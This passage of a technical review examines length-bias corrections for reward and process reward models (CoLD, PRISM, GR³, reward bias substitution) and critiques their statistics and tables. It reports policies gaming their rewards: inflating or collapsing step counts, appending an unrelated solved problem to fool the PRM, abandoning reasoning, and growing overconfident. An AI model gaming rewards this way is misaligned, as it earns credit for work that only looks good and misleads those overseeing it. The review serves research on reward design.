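| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% → 31.4% | 59.1% → 60.3% | 44.8% → 45.9% | 350 → 276 |

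Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but the average gain was only about one point for the two smaller policies. On MATH500, the gain for MetaMath-Mistral-7B was one question out of 500.

CoLD also helped with two much stronger policies, which Zheng and colleagues tested only on MATH500. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the chosen solutions were about 30% shorter. The gain for Qwen3-Next-80B is the largest in the paper, so CoLD's benefit doesn't seem limited to weak policies. Zheng and colleagues also added CoLD to VersaPRM, a PRM for several subjects, and report higher accuracy and shorter answers in fields outside mathematics, such as chemistry, economics and philosophy.

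A developer can also train only the bias estimator and leave an existing PRM as it is. This took about three hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with five hours on four data-centre GPUs for joint training. Zheng and colleagues tried it, together with the length penalty, on three PRMs that other groups had trained:

| Average accuracy | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
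| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.4% → 59.9% | 46.3% → 46.5% | 43.9% → 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 59.5% → 61.7% | 49.6% → 51.0% | 45.5% → 46.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.3% → 62.2% | 54.3% → 53.4% | 45.8% → 46.3% |

Average accuracy rose in eight of the nine pairs and fell by 0.9 points in the other, for a mean gain of 0.6 points. Almost all of the gain came from MATH500. On GSM-Plus, accuracy rose in five pairs and fell in four, and the mean change was close to zero. The chosen solutions became shorter every time. The two pairs with the largest gains were those where the uncorrected PRM had chosen the longest solutions, as one would expect if the correction removes a preference for length.

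### Which parts of CoLD matter

Zheng and colleagues also removed the components of CoLD one at a time. The table gives average accuracy, with mean length in brackets.

| | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 57.9% (440) | 48.2% (445) | 44.8% (350) |
| Penalty alone | 58.2% (398) | 48.4% (381) | 44.7% (328) |
| Estimator alone | 58.2% (414) | 48.5% (438) | 44.5% (342) |
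| Penalty and estimator | 60.1% (315) | 49.2% (308) | 45.5% (284) |
| Estimator and joint training | 60.7% (366) | 48.8% (421) | 45.5% (330) |
| All three | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |

For Llama-3-70B, the penalty and the estimator each add 0.3 points alone but 2.2 points together. Zheng and colleagues describe them as complementary, with the estimator handling wordy style and the penalty handling sheer length. The formula for the corrected score suggests a simpler explanation:

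$$r' = s\,(r - c) - \alpha\,\ell$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $s$ is the estimator's output squeezed between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a constant. If $s$ is 0.3 for two steps whose PRM scores differ by 0.10, the difference shrinks to 0.03. With $\alpha$ = 0.0001, a length difference of 300 tokens is then enough to reverse their order, compared with 1,000 tokens under the penalty alone. The estimator's outputs in the paper's worked example lie between 0.25 and 0.33. If those values of $s$ are typical, adding the estimator makes the penalty about three times as strong. A plain penalty with a larger $\alpha$ might achieve part of the gain, but Zheng and colleagues varied $\alpha$ only with all three components in place.

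The constant $c$ also determines whether the estimator penalizes verbosity. Suppose $s$ rises from 0.3 to 0.4 when a step becomes wordier, and the PRM's score is 0.9. With $c$ = 1.1, the first term falls from −0.06 to −0.08, which penalizes the added words. It rises from 0.06 to 0.08 if $c$ is 0.7, so the added words are rewarded. Zheng and colleagues found that 1.1 worked best for Llama-3-70B and 0.7 for MetaMath-Mistral-7B. They recommend 1.1 for all policies and regard the method as robust to this choice. But if the best setting for one policy rewards wordiness in good steps, the gain for that policy probably doesn't come from removing a bonus for wordiness.

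The noise in the estimator's input seems to matter more. Zheng and colleagues hide the meaning of a step by shifting each token's number in the vocabulary by a random amount of up to five, which usually turns it into an unrelated token. Without this noise, average accuracy for Llama-3-70B fell from 61.5% to 59.3%, and the chosen solutions became longer. These results support the worry that an estimator able to read the text will learn quality as well as length. Shifts of up to 10 or 15 worked about as well.

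Joint training added 1.4 points for Llama-3-70B on top of the penalty and the estimator, but only 0.1 and 0.4 for the other policies. It produces a different PRM, so some of that difference may come from variation between training runs.

### Corrections borrowed from whole-answer models

Zheng and colleagues also applied four corrections from RLHF to their PRM. Huang and colleagues' two calibration methods appear in the table as local averages and weighted regression.

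| | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 57.9% (440) | 48.2% (445) | 44.8% (350) |
| Product of experts | 59.2% (369) | 46.3% (391) | 43.9% (320) |
| ALBM | 57.6% (480) | 43.8% (498) | 40.9% (418) |
| Local averages | 55.4% (467) | 44.8% (487) | 41.4% (385) |
| Weighted regression | 54.3% (445) | 41.2% (431) | 37.1% (391) |
| CoLD | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |

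Only the product of experts improved on the uncorrected PRM, and only for one policy. The regression, which had raised accuracy on RewardBench, lost 3.6 to 7.7 points.

Surprisingly, several of these length corrections led the PRM to choose longer solutions. ALBM keeps its length score when it rates a step, so it can favour long steps by design. The calibration methods may have failed because they fit one curve to all problems. If harder problems have longer steps and lower scores, subtracting that trend raises the scores of long steps, even if the PRM already scores padding too highly. Zheng and colleagues do not show the fitted curves, so this explanation is a guess.

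The comparison also gives CoLD an advantage, because its settings are the ones that did best on the same test questions, while the paper reports no tuning for the borrowed methods. Their poor results are a good reason not to apply a whole-answer correction to a PRM unchanged, but an adapted version could do better.

### A pool made of copies

Half of the 16 solutions in each pool are lengthened copies of the other half, which affects how to read the fall in length.

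Suppose the originals average 240 tokens and the copies 460. If a PRM picks a copy for nine questions out of ten, its chosen solutions average 438 tokens. If a correction makes it pick the corresponding originals nine times out of ten instead, the average drops to 262. Zheng and colleagues report almost exactly this drop for Llama-3-70B, and in this example no answer changes. The shorter lengths show that CoLD stops the PRM from preferring padded copies, but not how much shorter the chosen solutions would be if the policy had written all 16 itself.

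The accuracy gains are harder to dismiss, because accuracy changes only when the PRM picks a different original solution or its copy. Right and wrong solutions both have copies, so the test favors neither. But the size of the gains may not carry over to ordinary pools. Correcting length bias should help more there if a policy's wrong solutions tend to be long-winded, since the bias would do more damage than in this test. The correction could lower accuracy if the policy's longer solutions tend to be the complete ones.

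Running the test on only the eight original solutions would answer much of this. Zheng and colleagues tested pools of 2, 4, 8 and 16 solutions, and full CoLD outperformed the uncorrected PRM at every size, but they do not say how many solutions in the smaller pools were copies.

The abstract describes the result as better accuracy in step selection, but this experiment selects complete solutions. The minimum rule ranks each solution by its lowest step score. If a correction changes the other five scores in a six-step solution and the lowest score stays the lowest, the ranking doesn't change. In beam search, each of those five scores could have decided which partial solution was kept. A correction could therefore matter more in step selection than this test suggests. Its mistakes could also matter more, because beam search doesn't return to partial solutions it has discarded.

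### How large the sampling error is

For Llama-3-70B, the gain of 4.4 points on MATH500 means 22 more correct answers. Both versions of the PRM chose from the same pools, so the sampling error depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. If CoLD turned 41 wrong answers into right ones and 19 right answers into wrong ones, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the gain would be nearly three standard errors. If the numbers were 91 and 69, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the same gain could plausibly be chance.

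The MATH500 gains are one question for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and five for MuggleMath-13B, too few to mean much on their own. The results point in the same direction across policies, which is better evidence, but the comparisons are far from independent because they use the same questions and mostly the same trained PRM.

Zheng and colleagues mark many gains as significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test, but at least one of these marks looks wrong. With MuggleMath-13B, the penalty and estimator raised MATH500 accuracy from 30.4% to 31.0%, a gain of three questions. Even if three wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

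There are also errors in the published tables:

- For the penalty alone with Llama-3-70B, MATH500 accuracy is 44.8% in the main results and 43.2% in the ablation. Both tables give an average of 58.2%, which fits only the higher figure.
- For the uncorrected PRM with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH500 accuracy is 37.0% in the main results and 30.4% in the ablation. The lower figure and the length beside it are identical to those for MuggleMath-13B, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong row.
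- The printed average for the weighted regression with Llama-3-70B is 47.2%, but its two entries average 54.3%.

The first error affects Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a penalty alone can lower overall accuracy. With the figure of 44.8%, average accuracy falls only for MuggleMath-13B, by 0.1 points. Because of the second error, a reader who took the baseline from the ablation would calculate CoLD's gain for MetaMath-Mistral-7B on MATH500 as 6.8 points instead of 0.2.

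### Finding the first wrong step

A correction could improve the choice between padded copies while making the PRM worse at judging mathematics. To check for this, Zheng and colleagues used ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero.

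CoLD's PRM had an average F1 of 60.9 over the four parts of the benchmark. The results table has no row for the same PRM without the correction, so it doesn't show directly whether the correction helped. The closest substitute is another PRM trained on PRM800K from a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size, which averaged 56.5. CoLD's lead was 0.4 points on GSM8K, the easiest part, and 7.0 points on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems. The correction therefore probably did no serious damage, but the lead may not come from it, because two groups training on the same data can easily get different results for other reasons.

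Zheng and colleagues write that CoLD outperforms nearly all open-source baselines. Their comparison omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although they use a PRM from that series in their best-of-16 tests. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 score of about 73 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, about 12 points higher than CoLD's.

A higher ProcessBench score also doesn't guarantee better choices between solutions. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues trained six PRMs from the same base model with different methods. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in best-of-N on MATH-500, using ordinary solutions from three policies in pools of 8, 32 and 64.

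| Training method | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Average best-of-N accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LCA | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |

SCAN and Math-Shepherd had the two lowest F1 scores but came second and third in choosing solutions. A PRM can choose solutions well but be poor at finding the first error, because best-of-N requires only the right ranking, while finding the first error requires a sensible cut-off between good and bad scores.

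Taking the most common final answer gave 50.2%, better than two of the six PRMs. This would also be a useful baseline for CoLD, because padding cannot affect it. Each faithful copy repeats its original's answer, so a vote among all 16 solutions picks the same answer as a vote among the eight originals.

### Evidence from step-by-step search

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) corrected PRM scores and used them to choose steps while the policy was still generating its solution. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a PRM, using more than 190,000 reasoning steps. They then labelled the steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and looked for features whose average activation differed strongly between those steps and all others.

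Deleting such a feature is one way to correct the score. Song and colleagues instead set it to each of several typical values, score the step with the PRM each time, and average the scores, weighted by how common each value is. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the values occur in 20%, 30% and 50% of steps, the corrected score is 0.72, whatever the feature's actual value was.

They ran beam search with four partial solutions and eight candidate steps per expansion, using three policies and two PRMs. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and dataset. On MATH the average went from 57.3% to 60.2%, with gains between 2.0 and 3.6 points. On GSM8K it went from 77.9% to 79.5%, though the strongest policy, which already solved almost 97% of the problems, gained at most half a point.

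These results show that correcting a PRM's scores can improve step selection without retraining the PRM, but they provide little evidence about length. Song and colleagues list step length, style and common phrases among the properties that might mislead a PRM, but they never vary length separately or report the length of the chosen steps. A feature can also be more active in wrong, high-scoring steps because it represents a particular kind of mistake, so the labels don't isolate length either.

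The correction lowered the scores of the labelled steps by only about 0.04 on average, while changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. One wrong step in the examples scored 0.973, so a drop of about 0.04 would matter mainly between candidates with close scores.

Agrawal and colleagues trace a different PRM error to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A PRM trained on such data with cross-entropy learns to accept too many steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the incorrect steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones.

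They show why wrongly accepted solutions are so costly in best-of-N. Suppose a PRM gives only a yes or a no, accepts every correct solution, and also accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the policy's solutions is correct, accuracy with a very large pool approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

With $p$ = 0.4 and $a$ = 0.5, the limit is 57%, however many solutions the policy writes. Halving $a$ raises it to 73%. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions imposes no such limit, because a larger pool will eventually contain a correct solution that passes.

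A larger pool of solutions gives a PRM more chances to choose a wrong one that it overrates, whether because of its length or for another reason. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the uncorrected PRM sometimes chose worse solutions as the pool grew. They took this as a sign of length bias, but it could have other causes.

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of candidate next steps that continue the same partial solution:

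$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(\text{correct step}) - r(\text{incorrect step})\big)$$

Taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as wrong at the current point gives more pairs without new labels. For example, a step that states the roots of an equation may be correct, but it isn't a valid next step before the equation has been simplified. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to pairs it scores more closely.

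On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training with the ordinary loss on the augmented data reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%. On ProcessBench, average F1 fell from about 73 to about 72.

Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 22% in beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N in tests on unlengthened solutions. These are the best cases, and the MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems, so the standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is about 5 points. Even so, the gains are large enough to suggest that a preference for length is only one reason PRMs choose badly, and perhaps not the main one.

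PRISM is not designed to remove length bias. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, and the procedure does not match the two steps for length, so the PRM can still learn to favour length if correct steps are usually longer than incorrect ones. The closest test is PRMBench's category for redundant steps, where the score rose modestly, from 49.1 to 53.5. Redundancy is a related problem that CoLD's test does not cover.

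A step rater can also be biased against long steps. *LUCID* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini's ratings of reasoning steps with the true labels. The share of steps that GPT-5-mini accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points too low for longer steps. Length may not be the cause, since long steps tend to come late in a solution and contain more calculation, and the model also underrates late steps. But if a developer used GPT-5-mini to choose steps, adding a length penalty would make correct long steps lose even more often.

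## What happens when a model is trained against the debiased reward

Training against the corrected reward moves the policy towards whatever answers that reward still overrates, whereas best-of-16 only selects from finished answers and doesn't change how the policy writes. A correction that works well in best-of-16 can therefore fail as a training signal.

### How GRPO uses the reward

Most recent tests train the policy with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question the policy samples a group of answers and the reward model scores them. GRPO then converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

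$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and developers usually add a KL penalty, as in PPO.

A length penalty changes the advantages. Suppose a group contains four answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, 4 points per 100 tokens | Advantage, 8 points per 100 tokens |
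| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 150 | 10 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.82 |
| B | 250 | 12 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.63 |
| C | 200 | 14 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| D | 200 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the stronger penalty, the answer with the lowest reward gets as much encouragement as the one with the highest, because it is short.

A fixed test set can miss flaws that training magnifies. Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's answers has a quirk that the reward model overrates by 7 points, and all answers would otherwise score the same. A test set of 500 answers sampled from the policy would more likely than not contain no answer with the quirk. But with a KL weight of 1, the best policy under this reward multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^7$, or about 1,100, so more than half of its answers would have it.

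### A length penalty that made the policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, while TriviaQA requires the model to answer in its own words.

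| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | – | unchanged |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy also became more confident while answering fewer factual questions correctly, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the change.

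Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature. Confidence is a likely substitute for length, because hedging adds words and a length penalty discourages it. They also found a link between length and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Eight language models responded to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Among 14,375 responses, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy too, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

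This experiment used a fixed penalty rather than one based on an estimate of the reward model's bias. Assuming about four characters per token, the penalty was 10 or 20 times as strong as the 0.001 points per character that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline, although scores from different reward models are on different scales. Fein and colleagues had found that a Skywork-Llama model of this size already scored wordy correct answers too low. The runs show the damage that an additive penalty can do, but a penalty matched to the actual bias might do less.

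It is also unclear whether confidence contributed to the fall in accuracy. A policy that writes less may be less accurate because it works out less before it answers. The definition of substitution requires only that another spurious feature changes and that true reward fails to rise, so meeting it doesn't show that one caused the other. Confidence is arguably not even spurious here, because it helped predict which answers were correct.

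### The effect of correlated features

A small mathematical model in the same paper shows how removing a length term can change confidence and quality. Each answer has a length $\phi_1$, a confidence $\phi_2$ and a quality $\phi_3$, all measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The true reward is $w\phi_3$, while the reward model's score is

$$\tilde{r} = a\,\phi_1 + b\,\phi_2 + w\,\phi_3$$

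The starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, and the matrix $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the three properties. If $c = (a, b, w)$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy under this reward has the averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

A property can therefore change even if the reward doesn't include it, as long as it correlates with one that the reward does include.

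Suppose $a$, $b$, $w$ and $\beta$ are all 1. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, while confidence and quality are unrelated. With the original reward, average confidence is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and average quality is $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$. Removing the length term sets $a$ to 0 and changes the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{(-0.5)\,a}{\beta} = 0.5, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true reward}} = -\frac{0.3\,a\,w}{\beta} = -0.3$$

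Removing the length term from the reward ends two effects. The term favoured longer answers, which tended to be less confident but better, so it had been holding confidence down and raising quality.

The correction also makes the scores less spread out. Their standard deviation falls from 1.61 to 1.41, and with the same KL penalty, smaller differences in reward change the policy less. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a version that scales the corrected scores back up to their original spread. (GRPO makes a similar adjustment when it divides by the group's standard deviation.)

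| Average in the trained policy | Length | Confidence | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Length term removed | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length term removed, spread restored | −0.23 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Restoring the spread recovers some of the lost quality but raises confidence further.

The result is different if the reward model never rewarded confidence, so that $b$ is 0. Removing the length term leaves exactly the true reward, yet quality still falls from 1.3 with the biased reward to 1.0, and confidence still rises by 0.5. The paper's definition counts this as harmful substitution, even though the reward is now correct and the trained policy is only as confident as the starting one. Restoring the spread raises quality to 1.61, which is above 1.3. The apparent harm came entirely from weaker training, so it matters whether a comparison keeps the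 strength of training equal.

### Why a fixed test cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained policy. They ask whether the true reward rises, and whether any spurious feature changes other than the one the correction targets. Changing only the two correlations in the example produces every class:

| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality |
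| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful mitigation | Rises | Unchanged | 0 | −0.3 |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Changed | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | Changed | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged | 0 | 0.3 |
| No effect | Stays the same | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality. Testing the correction at several strengths helps distinguish these causes, since weakening it fixes only the first. Corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them have a separate label. For example, a correction may work when the length effect is estimated from human votes but not when it is estimated from a language model's votes.

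These correlations describe the starting policy's answers. A benchmark such as RewardBench contains stored answers from other sources, which don't change with the policy a developer plans to train. The reward model and the correction don't change either, so every score calculated from the benchmark stays the same. The paper's main theorem uses this fact to construct four starting policies that lead to the first four outcomes in the table, although every measurement on the fixed test data is identical. Those measurements therefore can't predict which outcome will occur, even if the true reward of each stored answer is known.

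The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. In the example above, a developer who sampled answers from that policy could measure the correlations and tell the outcomes apart, but a sample of ordinary size could still miss rare answers that training would make common.

There is some evidence that the problem arises in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO.

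A second theorem proves that one can distinguish the first four outcomes by also using the answers of policies trained with and without the correction, their true rewards and a list of spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these data show whether true reward rose and which features changed. True reward is the difficult requirement, since developers train reward models because they can't easily measure it. In practice they have to rely on a substitute such as TriviaQA accuracy.

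### Published corrections under selection pressure

Best-of-N is a milder test than training, but it uses the policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues used it to re-test Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' linear probe, which removes a wordiness direction. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own method.

Calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, but not the within-prompt correlation that matters for selection. After calibration, the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval was negative for all four newer reward models and further from zero than before for three of them. On GSM8K it was positive for all five reward models and higher than before for the four newer ones. Calibration therefore pushed selection towards shorter answers on AlpacaEval and towards longer ones on GSM8K.

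Calibration had mixed effects on quality. It lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, one model lost 3.6 points of accuracy. The linear probe did better, causing a loss for only one reward model. Neither result shows substitution, because the re-test did not track other features such as confidence, and overcorrection could equally explain the losses.

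The paper also surveys 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting, although for calibration and the linear probe the evidence comes from the re-tests. Twelve others report better results for the policy's own answers but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 don't measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 measures the policy's confidence.

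Lamparth and colleagues conclude that no surveyed method has the evidence needed to certify success. They introduced this demanding standard themselves, and a correction that misses it hasn't necessarily failed. The twelve works that produced better policies are still evidence that debiasing can help, even if some also made their policies more confident.

### Length control without a loss in quality

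Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that much of the harm comes from subtracting the length penalty from the reward, because the policy can then earn reward by writing less, whether or not the answer is good. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two answers with the same quality score, if one is ten tokens shorter, it gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however small the penalty is.

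Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, so answers to a question that needs long answers can be longer for the same penalty. With $\alpha$ set to the chosen value of 0.33, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.77 at half the average length and to 0.54 at twice the average. For a reward of 0.1, the difference between those two lengths is only 0.03 points. The incentive to be brief therefore grows with the answer's reward and is zero when the reward is zero. GR³ still gives a higher score to the shorter of two answers with the same positive reward.

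To set $\alpha$, they ran a short trial at the start of training to find the largest value at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length would almost never get a negative advantage. This keeps the penalty from regularly discouraging good answers of average length.

The GR³ experiments used Qwen3 models with their long reasoning mode turned off, and the same Skywork reward model as Lamparth and colleagues. The table shows benchmark scores, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

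| | Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 77.2 (1,171) | 40.1 (737) | 50.2 (778) |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 90.6 (2,343) | 33.9 (1,993) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 92.8 (1,178) | 44.1 (859) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO at least doubled the length of answers. GR³ kept answers close to their original length and scored at least as well in every column. The answers grew at first, then shortened once quality stopped improving. In a separate comparison, additive penalties rapidly shortened answers and severely reduced performance at every strength tested.

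Training with plain GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score by 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lowered it by 6 on AlpacaEval, perhaps because the two benchmarks treat length differently. GR³ improved both scores, which makes its gains more convincing.

GR³ and the Llama experiment differ in their policies, prompts and measures of success, as well as in the form of the penalty. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers an answer, and those preferences may not reveal that a policy has become overconfident. The GR³ results are good evidence that a policy can improve on chat benchmarks without writing longer answers. Repeating the GR³ experiments with the confidence and TriviaQA measurements would show whether multiplying the reward by a penalty also avoids the side effects of subtracting one.

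Zheng and colleagues also report a favourable result from using CoLD's corrected process reward in GRPO. CoLD changes how tokens affect a step's score, but during training the policy can change how it divides a solution into steps.

### Changing the number of steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this when they trained a mathematics model with GRPO. Their PRM writes a short explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two kinds of verdict:

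$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps are correct according to the PRM and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution. Suppose a rejected solution has two correct steps and one wrong one, which gives a reward of 0.27. If the policy splits the two correct steps into ten, the reward rises to 0.36 without any improvement in the mathematics.

The policy learned to do this, and Rahman and colleagues call the result step inflation. On one problem, the policy used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps. Of the four rewards they compared, this one led to the lowest accuracy. A penalty on the number of tokens in each step would not prevent the splitting and could encourage it under the minimum rule.

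Another reward divided each step's value by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each while a single correct step earned 1. The policy learned to put the entire solution into one step. The number of steps can therefore rise or collapse with the same PRM, depending on how developers convert its outputs into a reward.

Using only the PRM's final verdict removed the incentive to change the number of steps but led to another exploit. The policy added an unrelated problem that it could already solve, the PRM accepted the solution because of that problem, and accuracy on the actual questions dropped to nearly zero. This happened even though the PRM that explained its verdicts had scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, above GPT-4o's 61.9. Once Rahman and colleagues required exactly one final answer and nothing after it, training on that PRM's final verdict reached an average accuracy of 47.4%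 on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on whether the answer matched the known solution reached 43.9%.

### A score that favours short answers

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) froze a critic that predicts whether a solution will succeed and used its score as the only reward for further training. The critic scored a random correct solution from a well-trained policy above a random incorrect one 96% of the time.

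The critic scored longer solutions lower, mostly because they were less accurate. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower (correlation −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether. An additive length penalty would have increased the bias against longer solutions.

The researchers corrected the score $v$ and then turned it into a yes-or-no reward:

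$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They estimated the length effect $b(\ell)$ for each tenth of the length range, comparing correct solutions only with each other, and likewise for incorrect ones. This leaves the difference between correct and incorrect solutions in the score. They set the threshold $\tau$ so that the share of accepted solutions matched the share that were correct. The resulting reward agreed with the true outcome for 93.4% of the 512 solutions used to fit it.

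The length correction wasn't enough without the threshold. When the policy trained directly on the corrected score, its accuracy first rose above that of a policy trained on true outcomes, then fell. The policy exploited whatever dependence on length remained, and the strength of the correction determined whether it drifted towards longer or shorter solutions. With the threshold of 0.52, corrected scores of 0.60 and 0.95 both give a reward of 1, so the policy gains nothing by raising an accepted solution's score. Policies trained on this yes-or-no reward matched those trained on true outcomes.

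A threshold works well for mathematics because solutions are either right or wrong. For chat answers, it would discard the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one. The correction also stays fixed after the initial fit, so it could become inaccurate if the policy later produces solutions of very different lengths. The method still relied on labels, because the critic had been trained on about 560,000 solutions with known outcomes.

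### Checking a correction before relying on it

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

1. Use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and measure the change in true reward as well as the change in length.
2. Measure other features of the policy's answers, including at least confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how spread out the scores are before and after the correction, because a change in spread alters the strength of training even if every ranking stays the same.
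4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and estimate the length effect from differences between answers to the same question.

These checks can detect substitution only among the features someone chose to measure. They also compare averages, so they could miss a change that made half of a policy's answers more confident and the other half less confident.

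Measured averages will always differ a little by chance, so developers also have to decide how large a change must be before they treat it as real. In a small test, a real increase in overconfidence could fall below that threshold. For a PRM, the measurements should include the number of steps and whether the solution answers the question asked, since the policies in *ScalePRM* exploited both.
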